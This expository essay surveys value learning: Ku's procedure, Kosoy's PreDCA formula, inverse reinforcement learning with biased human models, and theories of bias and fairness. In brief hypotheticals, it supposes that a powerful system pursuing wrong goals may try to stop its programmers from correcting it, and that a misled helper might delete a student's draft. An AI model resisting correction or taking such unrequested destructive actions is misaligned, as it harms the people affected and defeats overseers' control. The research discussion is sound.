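2. *Choose the best one.* It should compress the account of how one brain state causes the next, and explain as much as possible. It should also be charitable, by making the person's beliefs coherent and their actions effective in serving their aims.
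3. *Work out what the thoughts are about.* The simplest ones refer to the person's own sensations. Others combine these logically and causally, as in "whatever is causing this sweet taste".
4. *Follow the person's own higher-order standards*, meaning their standards for what to value and how to decide. The procedure simulates every way the person might develop. It gives more weight to developments that satisfy those standards better, leave the person more recognisably themselves, and are more likely.
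5. *Combine the results for different people* into a single ranking of outcomes.

Step 1 uses evidence about the man's brain, which Armstrong and Mindermann's observer did not have. Two men can have the same policy and different brains. If the man's brain contains no list of everything he will ever do, with a 1 beside each item, then "he wants to do exactly what he does" does not mirror the brain's structure. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that the degenerate pairs are nearly the simplest is about policies, so it doesn't automatically apply to brains. Charity then counts against any remaining explanation on which the man is bad at getting what he wants.

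Step 4 can give an answer that counting the desserts the man takes would not. Suppose his brain contains the standard "want what keeps me healthy", and he craves cake only because his grandmother used to bake. The procedure's answer could then be that he values fruit, even if he has never taken it.

Several of the choices are Ku's, however. One algorithm may compress the brain better while another makes the man more coherent, and somebody has to decide how much compression to give up for more coherence. The last step also needs a way to compare people. *Value learning in the absence of ground truth* illustrates the difficulty with Alice and Bob, who want the same cookie. Bob may say it would give him 3.5 units of happiness and Alice may say it would give her 1, but their units need not be the same size. The philosophers Louis Narens and Brian Skyrms, whose theory the post describes, treat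 whatever comparison Alice and Bob settle on as a convention that could have been different.

The project is also far from producing anything that could run. Ku says that only the Kolmogorov complexity is strictly uncomputable and that a finite approximation could replace it, but that the rest could be "super-duper exponentially exponential". When a reader of the Berkeley summary asked how the procedure would choose between a middling outcome and an even chance of the best or the worst, Ku agreed that she would have to change the utility functions to cover gambles.

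### What counts as a distortion

Ku wants the simulated person to develop without "distortions" of value, and a commenter on the Berkeley summary asked how anyone could recognise one. "One person's bias may be another person's taste," the commenter wrote. Ku replied that a distortion is any change in values that does not come from satisfying the person's higher-order standards. She expects noise, biases and mere associations to be among the causes, but these are examples and not part of the definition.

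The commenter noticed that the same question then arises about the standard itself. If the man's standard is "never refuse food that somebody has baked for you", is that a standard or another distortion? Ku answered that, unless a standard applies to itself, we can judge whether it is rational only by another standard the person holds. She compared a standard that loses out to others to a reason that other reasons outweigh. The commenter also thought it strange to look for what is distinctive about someone by removing their distortions, since much of what makes people unique is their distortions. Ku doesn't believe in norms that hold for all agents. She expects different people's standards to overlap a good deal, because of their common evolutionary history, and to differ in subtler ways.

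Her definition answers the commenter's question by making the difference between bias and taste depend on the person, so the same craving can be a distortion in one man and a value in another. But the definition works only if the procedure has already identified the standards correctly, and it uses compression and charity to identify them in step 2.

### A better explanation for whom?

A commenter on *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong* raised a more basic objection, suggesting that preferences belong to our model of a person and are not something to look for inside the brain. In a simple thermostat, a metal strip bends with the temperature and opens or closes a switch. The same thermostat can serve opposite goals, depending on whether the switch controls a heater or an air conditioner, so nobody can tell what it is for by examining the thermostat alone.

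Ku replied that the simplest systems refer only to their own sensory states. A system refers to outside things if, given how it reasons, "the cause of this sensation" explains its workings and behaviour better than just "this sensation". The commenter asked whom the explanation is better for. An observer who could predict every particle in a person's brain would know which button the person was going to press without mentioning a want or a belief. The commenter would like to tell such an observer to "model me according to my own standards for intentionality".

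Ku had already said that physical states count as beliefs and desires when they play the right role, and that they are then perfectly real. She did not answer the commenter's last question in that discussion. She could have said that compression determines which explanation is better, without reference to anyone's point of view. But compression depends on a language, and the choice of language could decide between two interpretations of the same brain whose lengths differ by only a few bits.

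### Goals that behaviour serves well

Vanessa Kosoy, another AI safety researcher, has proposed to infer goals from how intelligently behaviour serves them. The idea is part of a plan for an AI system that would identify the people who could have prevented its existence and then pursue their goals. As *PreDCA: Vanessa Kosoy's alignment protocol* presents it, the probability that an agent has the utility function U is proportional to

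2^(−K(U)) / (share of random policies that serve U at least as well as the agent's own policy).

The numerator favours simple goals, and the denominator favours goals that the agent serves unusually well. If only one random policy in a million does as well as the agent, the goal becomes a million times as probable, a gain of about 20 bits.

Suppose that over 250 lunches the man takes cake from Monday to Thursday and fruit on Friday, and that under a random policy a fair coin toss decides each lunch.

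| Goal | Share of random policies that do at least as well | Bits in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| As much cake as possible | About 1 in 10²² | 73 |
| As much fruit as possible | Nearly all | 0 |
| Exactly what he does | 1 in 2²⁵⁰ | 250 |
| Anything but what he does | All | 0 |
| Nothing | All | 0 |

The formula gives no credit to two of the degenerate explanations and, unlike simplicity alone, can separate a goal from its opposite. But "exactly what he does" beats cake by 177 bits, and writing down his weekly routine takes far fewer than 177 extra bits. A commenter on the post objected that, with enough actions to explain, the formula would imply that the commenter's only goal was to act just as an exact copy of their brain would.

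The reply was to draw the random policies from a simplicity prior instead of a fair coin. The man's own routine then turns up with a probability of about 2^(−K(π)), and since it does at least as well as itself, no goal can earn more than about K(π) bits. "Exactly what he does" takes about that many bits to write, so its advantage disappears. But in the canteen, cake loses its advantage too. "Always take cake" is shorter than the man's routine and gets him more cake, so his routine isn't a clever way to pursue it. The formula can pick out a goal only if serving it well takes a policy much more complicated than the goal itself, as winning at chess does.

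The central assumption is that people are better at getting what they want than a random policy. That is plausible for most goals, but it counts against the conclusion that a person wants something they regularly fail to get, such as giving up smoking. Another commenter objected that the formula would rate crude values as more probable than considered ones. Suppose one utility function values happiness as certain chemical states in the brain, and another values it as people would if they were much wiser, so that keeping brains happy in vats doesn't count. Ordinary human behaviour may serve both about equally well. If the crude version is 20 bits shorter, it is about a million times as probable.

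Kosoy has said that she suspects her definition leaves the goals of imperfect agents somewhat ambiguous, and that an arbitrary choice or some risk-averse rule could probably resolve the ambiguity. An arbitrary choice would be harmless among goals that recommend nearly the same actions, but not when one goal recommends the cake and another the fruit.

### The programmer's assumptions and everybody's

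Normative assumptions enter a system through the people who build it, often without their noticing. Gorman and Armstrong point out that programmers may add one whenever they correct an "obvious" error or give data an "obvious" label. Armstrong has made the same point about clickbait. A company that wants to show less of it can train a network on examples its programmers have labelled, just as it would to recognise photographs of dogs. Whether something is a dog doesn't depend on the viewer, but clickbait is what people click on and don't really want to see, so every label is a judgement about somebody's values.

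This works fairly well if the programmers and the users make the same assumptions. Armstrong thinks they mostly do, because evolution has given people very similar ways of interpreting one another. A shared assumption is better than one programmer's opinion, since the person whose values are being inferred would probably accept it. It is still a bias in the inductive sense, and Joan Miller's comparison of Americans and Indians suggests that people share fewer assumptions than they think. When everybody agrees, nobody is likely to notice a mistake. People in 1500, for example, could easily have agreed on a mistaken account of what an accused witch wanted.

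Gorman and Armstrong expect programmers to work by trial and error, adding assumptions, watching what the system does and then refining the assumptions. Until the programmers finish, the system is pursuing the wrong goals. If it becomes powerful before then, it may try to stop them from adding more assumptions.

### The person's own standards

Letting the man decide what counts as his mistake seems fairest, and it would also save work, because nobody can list every exception in advance. *Value learning in the absence of ground truth* gives the example of leaving a party early, which is usually fine but not at your sister's bachelorette party. A commenter on that post said we don't have time to write down a complete ethics, and recommended giving AI systems rules for what makes a rule good.

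But the man's standards are values too, and an observer has to infer them from the same brain and behaviour. Suppose he says, "Don't judge me by my tray." He may believe that his considered opinions count for more than his choices. Or he may be content to be judged by his choices and say this because it sounds better in front of his doctor. The standards that were supposed to settle whether he wants cake or fruit are therefore ambiguous in the same way.

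One might require an interpretation to be self-consistent. If we interpret the man as wanting a certain dessert and holding a certain standard for judging what he wants, then applying that standard to him should give the same dessert. The choice of standard can change the result. For example, he might take cake but say he wants fruit.

| What he wants | How he thinks others should judge him | What that standard gives | Consistent? |
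|---|---|---|---|
| Cake | By what he takes | Cake | Yes |
| Cake | By what he says | Fruit | No |
| Fruit | By what he takes | Cake | No |
| Fruit | By what he says | Fruit | Yes |

The requirement rules out two of the four interpretations. The other two are the original explanations of his lunches, and each now has a standard that supports it.

Ku's procedure avoids this circle because it finds the man's standards by compression and charity, without relying on those standards, and only then follows them. The assumptions it uses to find them are Ku's and not his. This may be acceptable, because Ku does not have to decide whether fruit is better than cake, and she can apply the same assumptions to the pastry cook and the dietitian and get different answers. But if her idea of charity is slightly wrong, the procedure could find the wrong standards and then follow them.

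The canteen has no causal model of anyone's brain, but it could show the man both interpretations of his lunches and ask which he accepts. Before asking, it would have to decide whether to use his answer from before lunch or from after it.

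## Methods that reduce bias, and how well they have been measured to work

Nobody can infer a person's values without assumptions, but an observer can try to assume as little as possible or test which assumptions give better results. The best-known rule for assuming little is the principle of maximum entropy, which Jaynes proposed in 1957. He called the resulting estimate the least biased one that the given information allows, and "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information".

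### Jaynes's die

Suppose someone rolls a die many times and tells us only that the average was 4.5, when a fair die would average 3.5. Many sets of probabilities have this average. For example, fours and fives could each come up half the time. Jaynes's rule is to choose the set with the highest entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, because any other set would imply more certainty than the average supports.

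To find it, we maximise H while holding the total probability at 1 and the average at 4.5. With a multiplier for each condition, a and b, the derivative for every face i must be zero:

−ln pᵢ − 1 + a + b·i = 0, so pᵢ is proportional to e^(b·i).

Each face is therefore a fixed number of times as likely as the next lower face. For an average of 4.5, that number must be about 1.449, so b is about 0.371. The first row of the table gives the six probabilities.

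| What we list and what we know | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six faces, average 4.5 | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 |
| Nine patterns of pips, average 4.5 | 0.041 | 0.113 | 0.158 | 0.110 | 0.153 | 0.426 |
| Six faces, average 4.5, half of all rolls are sixes | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The second row is for someone who also lists which way the pips run. A two, a three and a six each look different after a quarter turn, so this person has nine outcomes instead of six. The average and the rule are the same, but the chance of a six rises from 0.347 to 0.426. When nothing is known about the average, the rule gives every listed outcome the same probability. The principle of indifference is therefore a special case of the rule, and both depend on how the outcomes are listed.

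The third row adds the fact that half of the rolls are sixes. The other faces must then average 3, and the rule gives each of them a probability of 0.1. The estimate should change with more information, but someone has to decide which facts to include and how firmly to hold them. Two rolls, a four and a five, also average 4.5. They are almost no evidence that the die is loaded, yet anyone who treats their average as a fixed condition gets the same estimate as in the first row. Jaynes's estimate is therefore the least biased one only relative to a list of outcomes and a list of facts.

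Another rule, proposed by the statistician José Bernardo in 1979, is to choose the prior under which the observer expects to learn the most from the data in the long run. This *reference prior* removes the dependence on scale that equal weights have. For the man's chance of taking cake, it gives the same result whether we describe that chance as a percentage or as log odds. If he has taken cake at X of n lunches, the chance that he takes it at the next is (X + ½)/(n + 1), which is Carnap's formula with λ = 1.

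However, a reference prior depends on how the observer planned to collect the data. After four cakes and then a fruit, the estimated chance of cake is 0.75 if the plan was to watch five lunches, and 0.82 if the plan was to stop at the first fruit. A reference prior also doesn't help the observer choose between the two explanations of the lunches, because both fit the man's desserts equally well.

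### From dice to people

Brian Ziebart and colleagues brought maximum entropy into inverse reinforcement learning in 2008. The outcomes are now the sequences of actions, τ, that a person could take. The facts are the averages of certain features, such as how much cake the person eats and how far they walk, which must match what the observer saw. The same calculation as for the die then gives

P(τ) proportional to e^(R(τ)),

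where R(τ) adds up the features of τ, each multiplied by a weight. The weights have the same role as b in the die, and the method treats them as the person's values. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, note that this is equivalent to assuming noisy rationality, the planner behind the earlier log-odds estimates, on which people choose better actions more often but not always.

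The claim that the exponent in e^(b·i) measures what someone values is an assumption about people that isn't part of the derivation. Applied to the loaded die, the same method would return a value of 0.371 for every extra pip, although a die doesn't want anything.

Because of that assumption, the method treats systematic mistakes as preferences. It estimates that the man in the canteen values cake 1.386 more than fruit, which is the log-odds of his choosing cake. Anything that makes him take cake more often, including weakness of will, raises that estimate. The formula allows for mistakes, but only those that become rarer as they become more serious.

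*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) illustrates the planning fallacy with a student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. If we assume the student is noisily rational, we can't tell whether they underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. Assuming the wrong bias can be just as bad. If we attribute the student's late nights of writing to a preference for immediate rewards, we may conclude that the student enjoys them, and a system trying to help might delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

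Skalse and Abate (2022) write in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that most methods assume people are optimal, noisily rational, or as random as their rewards allow. They cite a 2021 study in which Orsini and colleagues found detectable differences between data from real people and data generated by such models.

### Adding two known mistakes

Researchers can instead write particular mistakes into the planner. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) does this for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. If k is 1 and the steps are days, $110 tomorrow counts for $55 today, so the person takes $100 now. If both payments are moved 30 days later, the $100 counts for $3.23 and the $110 for $3.44, so the person prefers to wait for the $110,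 but changes their mind when day 30 arrives. A *naive* person doesn't foresee this change, while a *sophisticated* person does and plans around it.

Evans and colleagues put such people on a map with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. A naive person who likes the cafe best takes the shortest route towards it, but goes into a donut store on the way. A sophisticated person with the same tastes takes a longer route that avoids the store.

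The algorithm considers many combinations of tastes, beliefs, discounting and random noise. It gives each of these a uniform prior over a limited range and updates them all together. In one test, the data were two trips that ended at the donut store and one that took the longer route to the cafe. The algorithm put the probability that the person preferred the cafe at 0.59. A version without hyperbolic discounting inferred that the person preferred donuts and could account for the detour only as noise.

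Evans and colleagues compared their algorithm's inferences with people's judgements. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% thought the person preferred the cafe, with a margin of error of 7 points. In another experiment, 120 people rated explanations of a single trip after seeing two earlier ones that suggested a preference for the cafe. They gave the highest ratings to the explanation that the person gave in to temptation or, when the person had taken the detour, avoided it. Another 71 people wrote their own explanations without seeing any earlier trips. They and the algorithm agreed on the three most plausible kinds of explanation, but both ranked false beliefs and ordinary preferences above temptation.

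These results show that the algorithm can interpret simple behaviour roughly as people do, but they are weak evidence that its interpretations are correct. With a 7-point margin of error, the 54% majority could be an even split. People's judgements and the algorithm also rest on the same assumption about what counts as a mistake. Both can favour the cafe only because they count what the person would want from a distance, whereas someone who gives more weight to the wish of the moment would favour the donuts. Evans and colleagues say that finding an alternative to human judgement is a priority.

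### Learning the mistakes from data

People make many mistakes besides these two, and nobody has a complete list. Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner with a neural network, without specifying which mistakes to look for. They still made some assumptions, because Armstrong and Mindermann had proved that behaviour alone cannot separate the planner from the reward function. One was that the person plans the same way in similar situations. They also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the researchers already know what the person wanted in some of the tasks.

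They tested this on simulated people who moved around grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried rewards or penalties. Some of these people planned perfectly. Others were naive or sophisticated discounters, looked only a few steps ahead, or were too confident or not confident enough that their moves would work. Each type also had a noisy version, which makes twelve in all, and the researchers used 8,000 demonstrations for each. Because they had chosen the rewards, they could measure how much true reward a perfect planner would earn by following the inferred ones. The average scores, as a share of the maximum possible, were these:

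| How the method treats the planner | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assumes that it is perfect | 67.0% |
| Assumes noisy rationality | 79.7% |
| Learns it from 7,000 tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learns it, starting from a perfect planner | 85.0% or 86.4% |
| Learns it, with no such starting point | −3.9% or 2.6% |

The last two rows give two figures, one for training the planner and the rewards in turn and one for training them together. Scores can be negative because some squares carry penalties.

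By this measure, learning the planner reduced the error, most of all where the usual assumptions failed. The method that assumed the person was perfect scored 87.3% when that was true but only 8.5% when the same person was noisy. But learning worked only with the help of the second assumption, and when the researchers dropped it, the inferred rewards were almost worthless.

That version of the method still predicted better. When the researchers moved the walls and asked what a perfect planner would do next, the network that had trained on planner and rewards together with no starting point was right 72.4% of the time. The same network with a starting point was right 63.6% of the time, although it inferred the rewards far more accurately. Anyone choosing between the two by their predictions would therefore have picked the one that was worse at inferring rewards. This is an experimental example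 of the ambiguity in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

The network's approximate planning also lowered some scores. When Shah and colleagues replaced the network with an exact calculation that assumed a perfect planner, the score for perfect people rose from about 87% to 98.1%. They concluded that the loss from approximate planning was much larger than the gain from learning people's mistakes, and that a practical method would have to combine learning with what psychologists already know. But the exact calculation did badly for noisy people, and it averaged only 71.9% over all twelve types.

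### When mistakes are informative

A person who makes mistakes can sometimes reveal more about their values than one who doesn't. Suppose three people prefer cake to fruit by 1, 2 and 3 units. If they are perfectly rational, all three always take cake, and an observer can't tell them apart. If they are noisily rational, they take cake on about 73%, 88% and 95% of days, so an observer who watches for long enough can tell who values it most. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) prove in *Human irrationality* that this difference in information can be arbitrarily large. In some problems, perfectly rational behaviour contains no information about the reward function, while noisily rational behaviour identifies it completely.

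They also simulated a range of mistakes, including short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. Each problem was a small random world with ten states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions, and the observer knew exactly which mistake the person made and how strongly. They scored the observer on the probability it gave to the true reward function, using log loss, where lower is better. With enough data, every kind of mistake except a distorted sense of gains and losses had some strength at which the observer learned more than from a rational person.

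In a driving simulation, short-sighted drivers who cared a lot about speed sometimes swerved around the car in front, while drivers who looked further ahead merged in much the same way whatever they cared about. With four possible reward functions, an observer who has learned nothing has a log loss of ln 4, or about 1.386. The loss was still 1.383 after the observer watched drivers who planned seven steps ahead, but it fell to 0.690 when the drivers planned only three steps ahead, which is roughly equivalent to narrowing four candidates down to two.

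All this depends on having the right model of the person. When Chan and colleagues assumed noisy rationality for people with other flaws, the result was sometimes worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward nearby because they cannot see a larger one further away. An observer who assumes noisy rationality concludes that the far reward can't be much better. But in many cases, assuming the right kind of mistake worked much better than assuming noisy rationality, even when the assumed strength of the mistake was wrong.

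In the canteen example, the man's weakness of will would be just as informative as noise if the observer knew about it. The simulations assume that the observer does know, so they measure how useful that knowledge would be but don't test ways of getting it.

### How wrong can the model be?

No model of a person will be exactly right, so it matters whether a small error in the planner leads to a small error in the inferred values. Hong and colleagues prove one discouraging and one encouraging result about this, measuring the planner's error by how far the person's real choice probabilities are from the assumed ones.

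When choices lie on a continuous scale, such as how much milk to pour, an arbitrarily small error in the model of how a person chooses can make the usual method get their values badly wrong. The squared error can be more than half the largest possible. The proof uses a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, except that their choice probabilities have narrow spikes at exactly the amounts the observer recorded. Hong and colleagues doubt that such people exist, because the hypothetical person is constructed to fit the data.

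The encouraging result is a limit on the average error. If the planner satisfies a condition with a strength c, then

expected squared error in the values ≤ (2/c) × average error in the planner.

So halving the error in the planner halves the limit. Roughly, the condition is that if an option loses appeal as the reward changes, it must not regain that appeal as the reward changes further in the same direction. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because the chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that some simple navigation problems violate the condition. But in their simulations of short-sighted and overconfident people, small errors in the planner went with small errors in the values.

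Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are much less optimistic. They object that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward function fits the data best, which is seldom true, and use a poor measure of the distance between reward functions. By that measure, doubling all of a man's values can move his reward function a long way, even though he still wants the same things. If he values cake at 0.01 and fruit at −0.01, swapping the two values hardly moves his reward function but reverses his preference. Skalse and Abate use a distance that is zero when two reward functions rank all policies the same way.

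With this distance, they prove that no planner that varies continuously with the reward function, as noisy rationality does, can guarantee that a small error in the behaviour leads to only a small error in the inferred values. Suppose a man is nearly indifferent between cake and fruit. If he values cake 0.02 above fruit, he takes it on 50.5% of days, and if he values it 0.02 below, on 49.5%. A change of one percentage point in his behaviour therefore reverses his inferred preference. This mistake would hardly matter if he really were indifferent, but it would matter to him if he cared a lot and his choices were close to even because he paid no attention at the counter.

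Skalse and Abate's results about particular settings are more worrying. If the observer is wrong by any amount about how much the person discounts the future, the inferred reward function can be nearly unrelated to the true one. Suppose someone values a reward tomorrow at 0.9 of the same reward today. They are then indifferent between 99 today and 110 tomorrow, since 0.9 × 110 = 99, and they remain indifferent if both amounts are a million times larger. An observer who assumes 0.91 values tomorrow's reward at 100.1, so the trade looks like a gain, and a large enough version of it would seem to outweigh everything else the person cares about. Skalse and Abate prove the same for errors about how actions lead to outcomes. Being wrong about how noisy the person's choices are does no harm, however, because it scales all the inferred values by the same factor.

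Hong and colleagues, however, found that the error from a wrong discount rate grows only in proportion to the mistake. The two results are compatible because they allow different reward functions. Skalse and Abate allow reward functions with trades of any size that cancel out exactly at the true discount rate. They accept that excluding such functions might avoid the problem, as long as the true reward function is not excluded. Hong and colleagues' result applies when the reward function has a fixed form and the data determine its parameters. So whether a small error in the discount rate causes only a small error in the inferred values depends on what the observer has already assumed about the person's values.

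An observer can also be wrong about which options the person had. If the fruit has always run out by the time the man arrives, an observer who doesn't know this will count every cake as a rejection of fruit. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) describe an extreme case in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, where the learner believes that the person chose the worst available option under their true values, and so updates strongly towards the opposite values. They also found that some errors about the options do less harm than others, so a designer who has to guess may be able to err in the safer direction.

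### Averaging all the rewards that fit

Even with the right planner, many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) divides existing methods into those that pick any function that fits, those that prepare for the worst one and those that average over all of them. It favours averaging, arguing that picking one is too optimistic and preparing for the worst can be too cautious.

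Averaging is also convenient. With V_R(σ) again standing for the reward that a policy σ earns according to R, the helper's average regret is

average of max V_R − average of V_R(σ).

The first term does not depend on σ, and the second is the reward σ earns on the average reward function. So the helper minimises average regret by working out the average reward function and maximising it.

The average needs weights, and the common choice is to treat all values between −1 and 1 as equally likely. Lazzati and Metelli prove that this is biased towards some policies. Suppose the left counter has only yoghurt and the right counter has cake and fruit. If the three values are independent and uniform, each dessert is equally likely to be the best, so a man who always chooses the best goes left with probability 1/3 and right with probability 2/3. His policy also includes what he would take at the right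 counter, so there are two policies that go left, with probability 1/6 each, and two that go right, with probability 1/3 each.

Lazzati and Metelli propose averaging over a different set of reward functions, chosen so that every policy gets the same total weight. Measured by the weight on each policy, the bias falls to zero. But weighting policies equally means weighting values unequally, and Lazzati and Metelli note that the policies may not get equal weight in a new environment, which is where the helper will use the result. They treat this prior as a mathematical tool and do not claim that people's reward functions follow it.

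For someone who always chooses optimally, the average reward is 1 for whatever the person did in each situation and 0 for everything else. This is the same reward function as in "he wants to do exactly what he does", one of Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate explanations. If the man chooses fruit from the three desserts, the uniform prior gives fruit an average value of ½ and the others −¼ each, which rescale to 1 and 0. He may much prefer cake to yoghurt, but the average gives them the same value because his choice of fruit doesn't show which of the two he prefers.

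For a noisily rational person, the average value of each action is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of the most common action. In the canteen this is 0 for cake and −1.386 for fruit, the same difference that maximum entropy gave. Estimating these averages takes little data. If a perfectly rational person faces 20 situations, each occurring on at least 10% of days, about 60 days of records are enough to get the average exactly right with 95% confidence.

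Lazzati and Metelli also ran small simulations on 10-by-10 grids. They took an expert's behaviour from one grid and applied their method in a second, where the controls were reversed, so that "right" moved the agent left. The method tended to repeat the expert's actions, much like a policy designed to imitate them. An expert who pressed "right" probably wanted to reach something on the right, but a learner that repeats this in the second grid moves away from it. The researchers compared the method with imitation, not with a true reward, so these simulations do not show that averaging gets closer to what the expert wanted.

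The method also requires the observer to know the planner. If the observer gave the reversed planner equal weight, every reward function would cancel with its opposite and the average would be 0 for every dessert.

### Testing on people

In most of these experiments, the researchers could measure the error in the inferred values because they had invented the people and so knew their values. Chan and colleagues explain why they did not use real people. They could have asked volunteers for examples of their behaviour and for their reward functions, then tried to predict the reward functions from the behaviour. But the researchers would have had to infer each volunteer's reward function from what the volunteer said or did. If they misjudged the volunteer's mistakes when doing so, a method that made the same error would score well.

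Hong and colleagues partly avoided this problem by giving people a goal. Ten people played Lunar Lander, a computer game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The value to be inferred was a single number, the horizontal position of the pad, which the researchers had set. Players tended not to allow enough for gravity, and when the pad was off to one side they often crashed before reaching it. An observer who assumed that the flights went as the players intended would have inferred the wrong position for the pad.

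The researchers trained a program to imitate the players and mixed its behaviour, in growing proportions, into a model of a nearly perfect pilot. The closer the model came to the way people flew, the more accurately it located the pad, and the researchers saw no sign that small errors in the model caused large errors in the result. This is the best evidence among these experiments that a better model of human error leads to better inferences about real people. However, the experiment inferred only one number, the pad's location, in one game, and it assumed that the players wanted to land there, so it would have treated a player who wanted to crash as a bad pilot.

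A canteen could run a similar test by asking the man to fetch fruit for a colleague on fifty days and recording how often he comes back with cake. If he nearly always brings fruit, he can find the right counter and carry out a plan. But he may still be weak-willed about his own dessert, because it's easier to walk past a cake when the fruit is for somebody else.

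## Whether perfect neutrality is a coherent target

The experiments with invented people had a perfect score because the researchers knew the right answer. It is less clear that neutrality has a right answer. A target can be impossible to reach but still well defined. No baker can make a perfectly round cake, but we can tell which of two cakes is rounder. A target can also be undefined, as "the middle dish on the menu" is until someone says whether to sort the menu by price or by name. Or it can be clear and easy to reach but not worth pursuing, as when a canteen avoids ever serving the wrong dessert by serving none. Arguments against perfect neutrality often mix up these objections. The difference matters because a designer can still work towards a target that is merely out of reach.

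### Biased by what norm?

Thomas Kelly defends what he calls the norm-theoretic account of bias in *Bias* (2022). Gabbrielle Johnson explains in *Varieties of Bias* (2024) that, on this account, to be biased is to depart systematically from a genuine norm or standard of correctness. The norm can be moral, practical or epistemic (about knowledge and belief). For example, a cashier who gives the wrong change is biased if the mistakes always favour the canteen, but only careless if they are random.

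If Kelly is right, "perfectly unbiased" is undefined until we name a norm. Being right on average and giving the two explanations even odds are both possible norms, and some procedures meet them exactly. A designer could also name all the norms and call a procedure perfectly unbiased if it departs from none of them. That would be a definite target if the norms don't conflict.

Johnson and Louise Antony defend a different account, in which a bias, whether in a person or an algorithm, is much the same thing as an inductive bias. For example, a shaded circle on a page could show a bump or a dent. People see one or the other because their visual system assumes that light comes from above, which on land it usually does. Johnson counts this assumption as a bias without calling it good or bad. In her sense, "unbiased" can be understood without specifying a norm. A procedure that followed Epicurus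 and returned every explanation that fits the evidence would be unbiased, but the canteen couldn't use it to decide what to serve.

In *In Defense of Bias*, Kelly replies to Johnson that many typical cases of bias are not about filling gaps in the evidence. That seems right, since a manager who knows that the man wants fruit but serves him cake to earn a bonus has no gap to fill. Kelly also thinks that "bias" has a harmless sense as well as a critical one, while Selim Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues against positing a harmless sense. The example of the man's lunches is compatible with either view, as long as nobody uses the word in the harmless sense and then treats it as an accusation.

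### Equal on every division

Some norms of neutrality conflict. Carnap's weightings and Bertrand's chords show that equal weights on one division of the possibilities are unequal on another. If the man may want cake, fruit or yoghurt, equal weights on the three desserts give cake a probability of 1/3, but equal weights on "cake" and "something else" give it 1/2. A norm that requires equal weights on every division therefore can't be satisfied.

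No observer can meet that norm, because no such weights exist. With only two possibilities, the conflict disappears because there is only one way to divide them. That may be why a coin toss between cake and fruit looks so fair.

Conflicting demands are a worse problem than an unreachable ideal. A baker who can't make a perfectly round cake can still make a rounder one. But an observer who moves the probability of cake from 1/3 towards 1/2 satisfies one demand better and another worse, and the ideal of equal weights doesn't help anyone decide which demand matters more.

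The same kind of conflict arises when a procedure judges groups of people. Johnson's *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* discusses COMPAS, a program that American judges use to estimate how likely defendants are to reoffend. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was almost twice as likely to falsely label Black defendants as future criminals as it was white defendants. Researchers then compared three norms of fairness, which require that both groups have equally accurate scores, the same rate of false alarms, and the same rate of misses. Except in trivial cases, no program can satisfy all three.

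For example, suppose a canteen serves 100 day workers, 50 of whom want fruit, and 100 night workers, 20 of whom do. In each group, the procedure recognises 80% of the people who want fruit and wrongly classifies 20% of the rest as wanting it, so both error rates are the same for day and night workers.

- Among the day workers, it says "fruit" about 50 people and is right about 40 of them, or 80%.
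- Among the night workers, it says "fruit" about 32 people and is right about 16 of them, or 50%.

The same answer is therefore less reliable for a night worker. To reach 80% for the night workers with the same 16 correct answers, the procedure could make only four mistakes among the 80 who don't want fruit, a false alarm rate of 5%, compared with 20% for the day workers. The conflict would disappear only if fruit were equally popular in both groups or the procedure made no mistakes.

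*Whose?*, a textbook chapter on learning from people's preferences, concludes that no single system is fair by every measure and warns designers not to claim "technical neutrality". In one of its examples, an assistant learns from scientists' peer reviews. A senior professor writes 800 words per review, and an overworked postdoc, who may be just as expert, writes 400. If the assistant gives every word equal weight, the professor's habits count twice as much as the postdoc's, but if it gives both people equal weight, each of the postdoc's words counts twice as much as each of the professor's.

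Because of these conflicts, no procedure can be neutral in every respect, though one might still be exactly neutral in a particular respect.

### A neutral way to choose the neutral rule

When neutral rules conflict, there can also be more than one neutral way to choose between them. The friend who was buying chocolate had three random draws to choose from, which gave milk chocolate a chance of 2/3, 3/4 and 1/2. If the friend draws lots among the three, the chance of milk chocolate is 23/36, or about 64%. But the first two draws select an explanation of the man's bids and the third selects a gift, so the friend could instead toss a coin to choose the kind of draw, then draw lots within that kind. That makes the chance about 60%. To choose neutrally between these two lotteries, the friend would need another lottery, and so on without end.

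Johnson finds a similar regress in the choice of standards for inference, because any reason for preferring one list of standards needs its own reason. In a note, she suggests that justification has to stop somewhere, and that the decision to stop is pragmatic and so depends on values other than truth.

Sterkenburg calls this a natural suggestion, but he points out that it assumes designers must actively make such a decision. He also thinks people who demand an ultimate justification for induction won't get one from moral or political values. If such values could supply it, they would solve Hume's problem. This seems right, because if nothing ultimately justifies expecting the man to take cake tomorrow, a moral reason to hope he will doesn't justify it either.

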